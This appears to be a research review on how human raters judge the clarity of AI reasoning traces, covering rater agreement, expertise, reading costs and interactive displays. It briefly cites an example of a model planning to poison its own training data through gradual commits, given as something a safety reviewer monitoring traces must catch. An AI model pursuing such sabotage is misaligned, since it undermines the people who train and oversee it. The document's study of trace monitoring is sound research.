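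Differences in agreement may instead reflect how varied the texts are, a possibility that few of these studies address. Raters can easily tell a plan from a calculation, but fluent answers from similar models may hardly differ in clarity. In *LogiStory* (2026), 30 people rated picture stories made by eight methods, and alpha for readability was 0.70. Alpha rose to 0.84 when the analysis kept only four methods, chosen to be representative. The ratings themselves were the same, so the increase came from the choice of stories.

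The comparison in Ozeki and colleagues' study avoids most of these problems, because the people and the traces stayed the same and only the question changed. For the reasoning model's traces, "Does this contain explicit logical expressions?" and two similar questions gave more consistent results than "What style is this?" The test was small, and the researchers devised their rule for borderline cases after seeing the disagreements, but it suggests that a narrow question with such a rule helps more than a label alone.

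### Training, examples and narrower questions

Huang and colleagues showed their eight trainees explanations of low, moderate and high quality from each dataset. To pass the test that followed, the trainees had to sort five explanations into those three levels, once for clarity and once for informativeness, and get at least nine of the ten answers right. Two trainees failed. After more training, one passed and the other failed again, which left seven.

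This training may not explain all of the jump from 0.14 to 0.72. The second group were also graduate students instead of anonymous crowdworkers, and they spent an average of two minutes on each explanation. Some of the crowdworkers may have read carelessly. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to receive it or not.

*DECOR* (2024) offers better evidence that training can carry over to new texts. Its annotators practiced finding incoherent sentences in essays by learners of English, and the researchers added the mistakes from these sessions to the written instructions as examples. Two annotators then judged 72 sentences in context from five essays they hadn't practiced on, and reached a kappa of 0.83.

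The annotators in *ICLE++* (2026) disagreed on whether an essay with an unstated but easily inferred thesis deserves a high score for thesis clarity. They gave the same score to only 44.8% of essays, and alpha was 0.631. They said more scored examples and a description of each half-point would probably help. The same disagreement could arise over a reasoning trace that skips an obvious step.

Labeled examples may not improve agreement if raters can't learn from them. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), people read a trace and predicted whether the model's final response would be safe. Agreement was lower among people who first saw labeled examples (Fleiss' kappa of 0.290) than among those who didn't (0.502). Most of the people who saw the examples said it was hard to learn from them.

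Raters often find it easier to say where a problem is than what kind of problem it is. In *CoheSentia* (2023), annotators of machine-written stories agreed closely on the first sentence that didn't fit (alpha of 0.90), but much less on the specific reason. Asking raters to mark the first step they couldn't follow in a trace might therefore give more consistent answers than a five-point clarity scale, and it would also show a developer which step to fix.

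### Uniform raters can be wrong

Training can make raters agree by teaching them the researcher's opinion. In Huang and colleagues' test, candidates lost a point if they found an explanation confusing when the researchers considered it clear, and two such answers meant failure. The final alpha of 0.72 is partly a result of excluding candidates who failed. Such screening is harmless for tasks whose test answers are facts, but there is no objectively correct answer to whether an explanation is clear.

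Discussion has a similar effect. The five annotators in *MARCH* (2025) received example cases and talked through ambiguous ones in calibration sessions. They reached a Fleiss' kappa of 1.000 on relevance, faithfulness and correctness. Perfect agreement could mean that the answers were obvious, or that the sessions taught the annotators to resolve doubts in the same way.

A single biased source can also give consistent ratings. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate each explanation three times, and its ratings agreed at an alpha of 0.743, slightly higher than the trained students' alpha. But ChatGPT tended to rate explanations lower than the students did, especially for informativeness.

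Defenders of training can reply that untrained raters often disagree because they understood the question differently, and that explaining the question makes their answers more valid as well as more uniform. That is likely when trainers clarify what to judge, for example that repetition counts against a trace but a wrong answer doesn't. It is less clear that answers become more valid when trainers also tell raters how much repetition is too much.

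Where a correct answer exists, researchers can check raters' judgments against it. The people who predicted safe and unsafe responses were right 76% of the time with labeled examples and 78% without, a far smaller difference than the gap between their kappas. A comparable check for clarity ratings would be to test whether the trained raters' scores predict which traces untrained readers can follow.

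## What difference the rater's expertise makes

Two raters can understand a question about clarity in the same way and still disagree because one knows the subject and the other doesn't. Researchers therefore have to decide which kind of reader's judgments they want to measure before they recruit raters.

### Choosing the target reader

Traces have several kinds of reader. The user who asked the question may want to check the answer. A safety reviewer looks for signs of misbehavior in traces from many users, and can't be an expert in every subject they cover. A subject expert can check the technical steps. If the model is for the general public, the reader who matters most may be an average adult.

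Emmons and colleagues chose the user as the reader because they assume that the first person to monitor a trace is the one who wrote the prompt. But their LLM judge receives only the question, the trace and the answer, so it has to guess what the user knows. The question is a poor guide, because people often ask about things they don't understand. The judge's instructions also define legibility by a different reader, a "typical, unaided human". For coverage, the paper also allows for an expert reader, so a trace in another language or in code can get full marks if an expert who translated or decoded it would find every step.

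A safety reviewer needs some technical knowledge too. One example in the judge's instructions is a model that plans to poison its own training data through a series of gradual commits. Programmers call a saved change to code a commit. A reviewer who doesn't know the term could follow the grammar of the sentence without understanding what the model planned to do.

### One terse step

Suppose a competition problem asks for the smallest positive whole number whose square is a multiple of 30. A trace might read:

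> Need 30 | n². 30 is squarefree, so 30 | n. Smallest is 30.

A specialist would find this complete. The vertical bar means "divides", and "squarefree" means that no prime factor occurs twice, which is true of 30 because it is 2 × 3 × 5. If a prime divides n × n, it also divides n, so n is a multiple of 2, 3 and 5, and therefore of 30. A layperson may get nothing from the middle sentence except that the answer is probably 30.

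If "30 is squarefree" is deleted, the trace goes straight from 30 | n² to 30 | n. The layperson has one less unfamiliar word to deal with and may give the trace a higher score. The specialist may not notice the change, having supplied the reason from memory. But the deleted words justified the step, which would be wrong with 12 in place of 30, since 6² = 36 is a multiple of 12 but 6 is not.

Emmons and colleagues include a similar case among their triangle examples. A trace that consists only of the arithmetic, from √(3² + 4²) to 5, gets 4 out of 4 for legibility but 3 for coverage, because it omits the Pythagorean theorem. Many adults would supply the theorem without thinking, but a reader who has forgotten it could check every step of the arithmetic and still not know why the sides are squared.

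### Who has rated traces so far

Researchers have mostly used whichever raters they could get. Sun and colleagues hired crowdworkers, Bhambri and colleagues hired members of the public, and Chen and colleagues hired specialists. Other teams have used graduate students or labeled the traces themselves.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, makes the most thorough use of specialists. Fifteen experts, three for each branch of engineering, labeled every step of the models' responses to 60 problems as correct, correct by another route, incorrect, or not a claim. They gave a written reason for each of the 1,042 "incorrect" labels. Fleiss' kappa was 0.781 for steps, 0.880 for intermediate milestones and 0.966 for final answers. Each expert also relabeled seven responses blind, and the kappa between the two passes was 0.828. The experts agreed with one another almost as well as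 they agreed with themselves, so they probably had few lasting disagreements about correctness. The labels don't show whether a non-engineer could have followed the steps.

| Raters | Examples | Well placed to judge | Poorly placed to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers and members of the public | Sun and colleagues; Bhambri and colleagues | Where a general reader gets lost | Whether a technical step is correct, or a technical word necessary |
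| Graduate students | Huang and colleagues | Whether a text meets criteria they have learned | How it reads to people without their education |
| Authors of the study | Lee and colleagues | Whether a step fits the study's own categories | How clear a trace is to someone new to it |
| Domain specialists | Chen and colleagues; *EngTrace* | Whether a step is correct and a gap is harmless | Whether an outsider could fill the gap |

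No published study appears to have collected readability ratings of the same traces from experts and non-experts. Afolabi and colleagues had both laypeople and physicians rate chatbots' medical answers, but asked the two groups about different qualities. The closest comparison comes from mathematics teaching, where a group of 16 mathematicians and a group of 32 undergraduates each made 320 paired comparisons among ten explanations by mathematicians. The two groups' judgments were largely consistent, which suggests that experts and non-experts do not always differ. This may not hold for laypeople reading raw traces, because the undergraduates were studying at a university and the explanations came from people who teach.

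### Explicit text and prior knowledge

Research on school texts gives a more direct reason to expect a difference. Danielle McNamara and colleagues, in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), gave junior high school students one of four versions of a science text. The versions varied in how explicitly they linked neighboring sentences to each other and larger topics to each other. Students who knew little about the subject did better with the explicit text, while those who knew more did better with the least explicit one. The more knowledgeable students had this advantage only on measures of deeper understanding, such as questions that required an inference, and not in recalling what the text said.

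McNamara and colleagues explained this by saying that readers think harder about the content when they have to fill gaps and know enough to do so. Editing Research's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022) quotes their conclusion that overly explicit writing "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say". However, the benefit for knowledgeable readers has not been reliable, and in some comparisons the explicitness of the text made no difference to deeper understanding.

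Later work by McNamara and co-authors suggests that adding linking words without explanatory information is unlikely to be enough for young readers of a difficult text. For example, adding "therefore" before "30 | n" would not help a reader who doesn't know what the bar means.

These experiments measured comprehension, so they can't show how either group would have rated the texts. A knowledgeable student might have learned more from the terse version and still called the explicit one clearer. The students were also reading to learn, whereas someone reading a trace is often trying to check it.

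### Mathematicians and students on the same proofs

Proofs are a better match for traces in this respect, because people read proofs to check them. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed six short arguments to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at one British university. The students had taken two semesters of proof-based mathematics. Everyone judged whether each argument was a valid proof, while cameras under the screen recorded where they looked.

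| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it | Undergraduates who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear mistake) | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| 2 | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| 3 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| 4 (clear mistake) | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| 5 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| 6 (clear mistake) | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

The mathematicians always rejected the three clearly mistaken arguments. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgments, which is about what guessing would produce. But the mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three arguments.

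Argument 3 depends on nearly the same step as the trace about 30. It states that n × n is a multiple of 3 and concludes that n is too, without explaining why. All 12 mathematicians could presumably have supplied the reason, so they probably split five to seven over whether the argument had to include it. One mathematician complained that argument 5 had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood".

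The eye movements suggest that the two groups read differently. Students spent 55% of their time on formulas, and mathematicians spent 45%. Mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, and students did so 53 times. On argument 6, Inglis and Alcock counted how often people looked from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did this on average 14.9 more times where a step needed an unstated justification than where it didn't, and students did it 5.0 more times.

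So experts do work to fill gaps, at least when asked to look for errors. Eye movements can't show whether they remember the gaps afterwards, and experts' own accounts of their reading may be unreliable. One mathematician said she usually scans a whole proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed otherwise. Raters asked only for a clarity score have less reason to look for gaps, and may fill them without noticing that anything was missing. This is plausible for reasoning traces, but nobody has tested it.

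Students can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Weber (2008) describes an earlier study in which 13 mathematics majors judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them did so on legitimate mathematical grounds. A novice may likewise give a flawed trace a low score for reasons that have little to do with the flaw.

### Disagreement among experts

Mathematicians who disagree about an argument seem to be applying different standards rather than missing flaws. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians to evaluate a single argument from undergraduate calculus. They again disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it stood by it after reading an objection that other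 mathematicians had raised, although the objection should have changed their minds if they had simply missed something.

Experts can also change their standard depending on who they think wrote the text. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they believed a colleague or an undergraduate had written them. Knowing that a model wrote a trace may similarly affect how specialists rate it, so researchers should report what they told raters about who wrote it.

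Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed about typical proofs but were divided over a visual argument and one that relied on a computer. Those who disagreed also knew that many colleagues would not share their view.

Opinions about quality vary more. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, had 112 mathematicians rate how well 20 adjectives described one short proof in geometry, which they had taken from a book of supposedly perfect proofs. The adjectives measured beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness, four for each, with four more that rarely fit any proof. About 60% of the mathematicians scored the proof below the midpoint for beauty and 32% above it. The ratings fell into three groups:

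- 51 people found the proof beautiful, precise and useful.
- 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise.
- 36 gave it low scores on everything.

Neither research area nor career stage significantly predicted the ratings. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because each person tended to give similar answers to the four adjectives for a quality. Intricacy, which includes "dense" and "difficult", is the quality closest to readability, and all three groups gave it low average scores. The study covers only one proof, and mathematicians might disagree more or less about others.

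A different design produced far better agreement. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition, and found extremely high agreement about which explained it best. The side-by-side format may explain part of the difference, and so may having several proofs to tell apart. Using specialists therefore doesn't guarantee consistent ratings, and a panel of three may reflect the tastes of its particular members.

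### Reporting results by group

Averaging experts with novices can hide what both groups think. Suppose equal numbers of specialists and laypeople rate two versions of a trace from 1 to 5, one terse and one with every step explained:

| Raters | Terse version | Explained version |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Laypeople | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Everyone | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The two versions have the same overall average, although each group clearly prefers a different one. With four laypeople for every specialist, the explained version would win by 2.84 to 2.36. With four specialists for every layperson, the terse version would win by 4.04 to 3.56. If a developer saw only the average, their choice of style would depend on the mix of raters who had signed up.

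Researchers can avoid this by reporting the number of raters, the average score and the agreement for each group. If they need a single figure, they can weight the groups to match the model's expected readers and state the weights. However, measuring the difference between two groups' preferences takes a larger study. If the groups are the same size and their ratings are equally noisy, the difference has twice the standard error of the average preference, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many raters.

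To sort raters into groups, researchers need to test them on the knowledge that the traces rely on. For the trace about 30, they could ask whether n must be a multiple of 12 if n² is. General qualifications are a weak substitute. The undergraduates who did no better than chance on flawed proofs were all studying mathematics, and in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) neither education nor experience with AI predicted how accurately people read traces. Researchers who want to know how a trace reads to the public should report how their raters did on the test, but keep those who failed it.

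Researchers can ask raters a follow-up question to distinguish the reasons behind a score. Specialists could list anything they had to fill in themselves, which would reveal gaps that a high rating hides. Laypeople could mark whether they stopped at an unfamiliar word or at a missing step. If the problem is an unfamiliar word, such as "squarefree", a developer can add a definition and keep the word.

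## Long traces and the cost of careful reading

Comparing specialists with laypeople takes more raters, and each of them has to read every trace. When the traces are long, reading time can become a study's main cost.

### How long one trace takes

English prose has roughly three words for every four tokens, so a 10,000-token trace is about 7,500 words. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies of 18,573 people and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the trace would take about 32 minutes to read.

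If three people each read 200 such traces, they need about 315 hours in total. It can take ten raters to get a reliable average from unreliable individual ratings, and they would need about 1,050 hours. At the $12 an hour that Bhambri and colleagues offered, three raters would cost $3,780 and ten would cost $12,600. Each side-by-side comparison takes more than an hour because the rater has to read two traces.

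Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so reading one trace takes them 25 to 43 minutes. People reading in a second language are slower.

These estimates are probably too low for mathematics and code. An expression like √(3² + 4²) has no ordinary words, but a careful reader has to stop and work it out. Checking an argument also means going back, as the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study did dozens of times on short proofs. Brysbaert cites older estimates of 200 words a minute for people who expect a test and 138 for people memorizing a text. At 138, the trace would take 54 minutes. However, he found no evidence that readers have separate speeds for such purposes, except that scanning a text differs from reading it.

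In *TRAIL* (2025), annotators read the records of AI agents step by step and labeled the errors. This took an average of 30 minutes for each record of a research question and 40 minutes for each record of a software repair. Four rounds of checking brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that this process costs about $38 per record, assuming pay of $20 an hour. For another set of 184 records, which took 84.3 hours to label, it estimates $9.20 each.

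### Trace lengths in 2026

The length of a trace depends heavily on the model and the problem. *TRACE* (2026) reports average lengths from 503 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B to 5,199 for QwQ-32B. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) found that Grok-4.1-Fast generated an average of 1,866 tokens on the MATH-500 benchmark and 9,361 on AIME 2025.

Hard tasks can produce far more text. *OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) asked three models to prove that pairs of short programs always give the same output. At the highest reasoning effort, the median response ranged from 60,800 tokens for MiniMax-M3 to 114,000 for GLM-5.2. Only five of the 600 attempts produced a valid proof, so a reader would mostly have read failed attempts. Agents that search the web also leave long records. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), the records of failed searches averaged 73 messages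 and 65,100 tokens.

The table applies the same arithmetic to these lengths, some of which include the final answer as well as the trace:

| Text | Tokens | Time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, average in *TRACE* | 503 | 1.6 minutes |
| QwQ-32B, average in *TRACE* | 5,199 | 16 minutes |
| Grok-4.1-Fast on AIME 2025, average | 9,361 | 29 minutes |
| MiniMax-M3 on program proofs, median | 60,800 | 3.2 hours |
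| Failed web search, average | 65,100 | 3.4 hours |
| GLM-5.2 on program proofs, median | 114,000 | 6.0 hours |

One reading of a typical GLM-5.2 proof attempt would fill most of a working day, even if code read as quickly as prose.

### How studies save reading time

The simplest way to reduce the amount of reading is to use easy problems. *GIM* (2026) found that the number of tokens models use grows roughly exponentially with the difficulty of the question, so a study of easy questions contains few long traces. Such a study can't show whether readers lose track of an argument after several thousand words. Readers may also be able to solve an easy problem themselves and judge the answer without following the trace. In *ReTrace*, participants who saw only the raw text of traces for three easy problems correctly judged whether the answer was right in 17 of 18 cases.

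Other studies use only a few traces. Bhambri and colleagues used five questions, and *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) tested an error-detection program on 13 traces. Even those 13 contained 2,030 sentences, and a pool of ten annotators labeled the ones that made a checkable claim. With so few traces, a study can describe how people responded to those texts, but it shows little about how much a model's traces vary.

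Researchers can include more traces if only one person reads each, but they can't then measure agreement on those traces. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists looked for the first error in each trace. The paper notes that this takes subject knowledge and a close reading of the whole text. The physicists returned 204 annotations covering 198 traces, so very few traces had a second reader. Six annotators had separately scored the same 18 traces to estimate agreement. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if answers one step apart counted as agreement.

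*SearchAuditor* also gave each record to one person. Reading a whole record without guidance would have been too slow, so a language model first suggested passages that might contain the error, and the annotator then checked each suggestion and could change or reject it. This is a reasonable way to find errors, though annotators may overlook problems in passages the model didn't flag. It wouldn't work for rating readability, because someone who goes straight to the marked passages doesn't find out whether the whole record is easy to follow.

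Excerpts and summaries save raters time by changing the text they read. Raters who see only an excerpt can't judge whether the trace includes every step, because a step missing from the excerpt may appear elsewhere. If they read a summary instead, they are judging the work of the person or model that wrote it.

### What readers do with long text

Paying annotators to read a whole text doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies while software blurred all the text except the part under their mouse. The software recorded which words each person uncovered and for how long. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. A prompt and its two replies averaged 356 words, about a twentieth of the length of a 10,000-token trace. The researchers had excluded the longest 10% of items.

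People often didn't finish even these short texts. They skipped few words at the start of a reply and more toward the end, especially in the reply they rejected. Many had probably made up their minds partway through. The flat payment of $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs may have encouraged skipping, since people who skimmed earned more per hour.

In 54% of trials, participants returned to a section they had already left. They went back to the reply they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% ended by reading the reply they chose, perhaps as a last check.

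Agreement on the choices was low, with an alpha of 0.25. People who agreed were more likely to have reread a section. People who disagreed had more often gone back and forth between the two replies, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. Difficult pairs may have caused both the hesitation and the disagreement. People uncovered almost the same share of words whether they agreed (58%) or not (57%). Skipping therefore did not noticeably reduce agreement, though two people who both miss the end of a text can easily agree about it.

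Skipping could do more harm with a reasoning trace, because a late passage may overturn an earlier one. A rater who stops halfway could give the highest rating to an argument that the model later abandoned. In other traces, the second half adds little. In *ReTrace*, checking and refinement made up 65% of the steps in the trace for a school arithmetic problem and 88% in the trace for a question about a medieval war. A reader who stopped early would have understood the solution but might not have noticed how repetitive the trace was.

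Chen, Sritharan and colleagues asked nine experienced users of reasoning models about reading traces. Eight of them looked at traces sometimes or often. Each read an example containing errors, tried to find the errors and their causes, and then described the difficulties. Many called such traces too long, repetitive and badly organized. Four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. One said that the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier."

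The survey is too small to show how common these problems are, and all nine participants saw a trace with errors. Its most useful finding for rating studies is that participants read for different things. Some started with the model's plan, some looked for key assumptions or results, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Raters who differ in this way may give the same long trace different scores because they paid attention to different parts of it.

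### Rating passages

Researchers can reduce reading time by asking for ratings of randomly chosen passages. If three people each rate one 500-word passage from each of 200 traces, they need about 21 hours in total, instead of 315 for the full traces. This works well for qualities that raters can judge from a single passage, such as sentence length, grammar and unexpected changes of language.

Rating excerpts works poorly for anything that depends on distant parts of the trace. Suppose a trace uses *k* for the number of boxes and, 3,000 words later, for the number of items in each box. Both passages may be clear on their own. A rater who sees only the second will probably assume that the trace defined *k* earlier, but can't check. A stricter rater might take off a point for an undefined term that the trace had already explained.

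In one trace that Chen, Sritharan and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 had to find how many at bats a certain Yankees player had in 1977. Early on, it gave some statistics from memory and marked them as uncertain. Later it treated them as established without any new evidence. It also collected facts about another candidate, Roy White, but dropped him without making the comparison. Someone who read only a late passage would see a confident statement and have no reason to doubt it.

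Needless repetition is just as hard to see in a single passage. Zeng and colleagues describe a trace in which the model identified a misreading of the problem after an early "Wait". After a much later "Wait", it rechecked a step it had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens. A rater who read only the later passage could mistake it for sensible checking.

Suppose a trace consists of 20 passages and a rater sees three at random. The rater has a 15% chance of seeing any particular passage. If two passages contradict each other, the rater has only a 1.6% chance of seeing both. Adding raters would make the average score more precise, but the score would still describe passages read in isolation.

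A compromise is to have three raters read 20 of the 200 traces in full and rate one passage from each of the others. That takes about 50 hours. If the raters also score a passage from each of the 20 before reading the whole trace, researchers can check how well passage scores predict scores for whole traces. An estimate from 20 traces would be rough, but it could be enough to show that passage scores are a poor substitute for full readings.

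### Rating steps and dividing the work

Rating every step makes raters look at the whole trace and shows where they had trouble, but it doesn't save time and can be difficult. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators independently inspected every step in long records of AI agents. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.538 on whether a step contained an error and 0.378 on what became of the error later. The paper attributes the lower figure to the extra reasoning needed to connect a step with later references to it. Readers of a long trace have to make the same kind of connection.

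Asking raters whether each step is clear would miss this difficulty. Researchers could instead ask them which earlier result a step relies on, or have them mark the point where they no longer know what the reasoning is meant to establish. Both tasks concern the argument as a whole but still tie each answer to a specific place in the trace.

Splitting a trace among several raters saves each of them time. Ten people who each read a tenth of a 10,000-token trace need about three minutes apiece. But nobody reads the whole argument, so splitting has the same problems as rating passages. A low score for the seventh part is also hard to interpret, because that part may be harder to read or its rater may just be stricter. Having two people read each part would help with strict raters, but it would double the total reading time and still nobody would read the whole trace.

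### Time limits and attention checks

A time limit keeps costs predictable, but a short one prevents raters from reading carefully. A ten-minute limit on a 7,500-word trace would require reading 750 words a minute. Brysbaert reports an older estimate of 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning a text for particular words. Raters under such a limit could judge layout and tone, but they could hardly follow a difficult argument.

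Researchers can also discard ratings made in less than a minimum time. According to a review that Brysbaert cites, nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, so a rating of the same trace after less than seven and a half minutes can't come from a full reading. But a rater may have stopped because the trace was unreadable. One participant in *ReTrace* said valuable insights can be missed "because I just give up on reading it". Discarding these ratings would raise the average score of the worst traces. It would be better to record where raters stopped and why.

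Attention checks work best when they depend on the text. An instruction to "select 4 for this item" shows only that someone read the form. *Tracing How Annotators Think* suggests comprehension questions about the later part of a reply, where people skip most. For a trace, the question might be which earlier result the model corrected near the end. Raters who expect such a question may read more carefully than ordinary users, which makes their ratings better informed but less typical of everyday reading.

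### Interactive displays

Another approach is to make the trace easier to read. *ReTrace* uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to divide a DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases, such as exploring a solution and checking it, and to write a short summary of each. Two displays show the phases, one as nested boxes and the other as a timeline, and in both the reader can click through to the original text. Each of the 18 participants worked on three problems, one with each display and one with the raw text.

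| Result | Raw text | Nested boxes | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy (0 to 2, median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (percentage points, median) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Correctly judged whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
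| Ease of the task (1 to 7, median) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload on the NASA-TLX (0 to 100, median) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Participants rated the timeline significantly easier than the raw text, and the boxes significantly reduced reported workload. Estimates of the share of checking improved greatly, but the displays showed that share directly. Judgments of the answer were no better than with raw text, though there was almost no room for improvement. Participants also did not finish significantly faster. The team suggests that participants spent time exploring an unfamiliar interface, or that clicking through it cancelled out the time saved on reading.

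*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test with 125 undergraduates. Each student reviewed ten solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four formats. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error that the students had to find.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
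|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text for both verdicts and finding the wrong step. The verdicts are hard to interpret, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Finding the wrong step is better evidence, because giving the same answer every time doesn't help there. No two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for verdicts, wrong steps and time, which is probably a copying error.

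Zhou and colleagues limited the solutions to between four and seven steps, partly because longer ones might have overburdened the students. Their results are therefore weak evidence about traces that take half an hour to read, where a display could help more or become harder to use. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues tested *ReasonDiag*, their display that draws lines between steps and flags possible errors, with 16 users. The users rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but some found the lines confusing in dense traces, and one said it became "impossible to tell which node connects to which". They did not do the same tasks with raw text, so the study didn't measure how much the display helped. The flags also needed checking, because annotators had marked as errors only about 31% of the steps that the program flagged.

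A rating collected through a display reflects the layout and any summaries or labels that another model has added, as well as the trace itself. If Gemini turns a rambling trace into four tidy paragraphs, readers may find it clear without opening the original. Two models with very different traces could then get similar scores because the same program summarized both, and a developer might not notice that one model's traces had become harder to follow. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a model had put even the plain-text solutions into a standard template.

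If a product shows users the display, the display's rating is the one that matters. To learn about the trace as well, researchers can have one group rate the raw text and another rate the display. The difference between their scores would measure how much of the clarity comes from the display.

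## Felt and tested understanding of other kinds of text

A reader can find a text clear and still misunderstand its argument. Psychologists have compared how well readers think they understand a text with their test results since the mid-1980s, mostly for teaching texts. Later researchers made similar comparisons for health information and program code.

### Readers' judgments of their own comprehension

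Psychologists call readers' monitoring of their own understanding metacomprehension. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes a typical experiment, in which people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. The researchers correlate ratings with test scores separately for each reader, so a reader's general tendency to rate high or low doesn't affect the result.

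The usual statistic is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which compares the texts two at a time. A pair is concordant if the text with the higher rating also has the higher test score, and discordant if it has the lower score. Tied pairs don't count.

gamma = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

Suppose a reader rates four texts 5, 4, 3 and 2, and scores 60%, 80%, 40% and 50% on the tests. The higher-rated text has the higher score in four of the six pairs and the lower score in two, so gamma is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

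Most readers do worse than that. One meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.24, and *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (2026) puts the usual figure at 0.25 to 0.27. With a gamma of 0.24, a reader who gives two texts different ratings has understood the higher-rated one better about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Noise in the ratings and in short tests explains part of the weak relationship. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.7 and the tests 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.24 would be about 0.41 without the noise. *Metacomprehension*, a 2007 review, argues that the most common research method may lower accuracy, and presents evidence that people can judge their understanding very well with a different method.

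Gamma measures relative accuracy, which is whether a reader can tell which texts they understood better. Absolute accuracy is whether a reader's judgment of how well they understood matches how well they actually did. *Calibration Research* gives the example of a student who correctly predicts a test score of 85% but was confident about the wrong answers and doubtful about the right ones. The student's absolute accuracy is good and their relative accuracy is poor. Research on metacomprehension has found little or no relation between the two. A developer who compares two models' traces depends on raters' relative accuracy, while a reviewer who reads one trace and decides they have understood it depends on their own absolute accuracy.

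### Health information

These correlations describe individual readers, but studies of traces usually report averages over many people. Research on health information has compared such averages with test results.

Leroy, Endicott and colleagues (2013), in *User Evaluation of the Effects of a Text Simplification Algorithm*, distinguished perceived difficulty, or how hard a text seems, from actual difficulty, measured by how well people answer questions about it. Their program flagged words that are uncommon on the web and suggested easier ones, and a medical librarian chose among the suggestions. In a sentence about gout, "purine metabolism" became the processing of a chemical substance called purine.

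The 99 participants, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, each read one original and one simplified text, on asthma and liver cirrhosis. They answered five questions with the text in view. They also answered seven questions about common myths before reading and again afterwards, without the text. At the end of the study, they listed the facts they remembered.

| Measure | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
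| Perceived difficulty (1 is very easy, 5 is very hard) | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers with the text in view | 52% | 63% |
| Gain in correct answers from before to after reading | 9 points | 18 points |
| Facts listed from memory | 4.66 | 5.04 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the last. On average, the simpler wording seemed easier and helped people understand. But participants rated the difficulty of five separate snippets, shown in original and simplified versions side by side, and not the two texts they were tested on. The study therefore can't show whether the people who found a text easy were the ones who understood it. Education correlated with the number of correct answers (0.24) but not significantly with the difficulty ratings, which suggests that the two measure different things.

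Test scores can also mislead, because readers may already know some of the answers. With the text in view, participants answered more questions correctly about asthma than about cirrhosis, yet they learned less from the asthma text (a gain of 6 points, compared with 20). They may have known more about asthma beforehand. *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics* (2022) gives a clearer example. On one true/false question, 78% of people who read the simplified text answered correctly, compared with 52% of those who read the original. Before reading, 59% and 33% had answered correctly. Both groups gained 19 points, so the simplification made no difference on that question.

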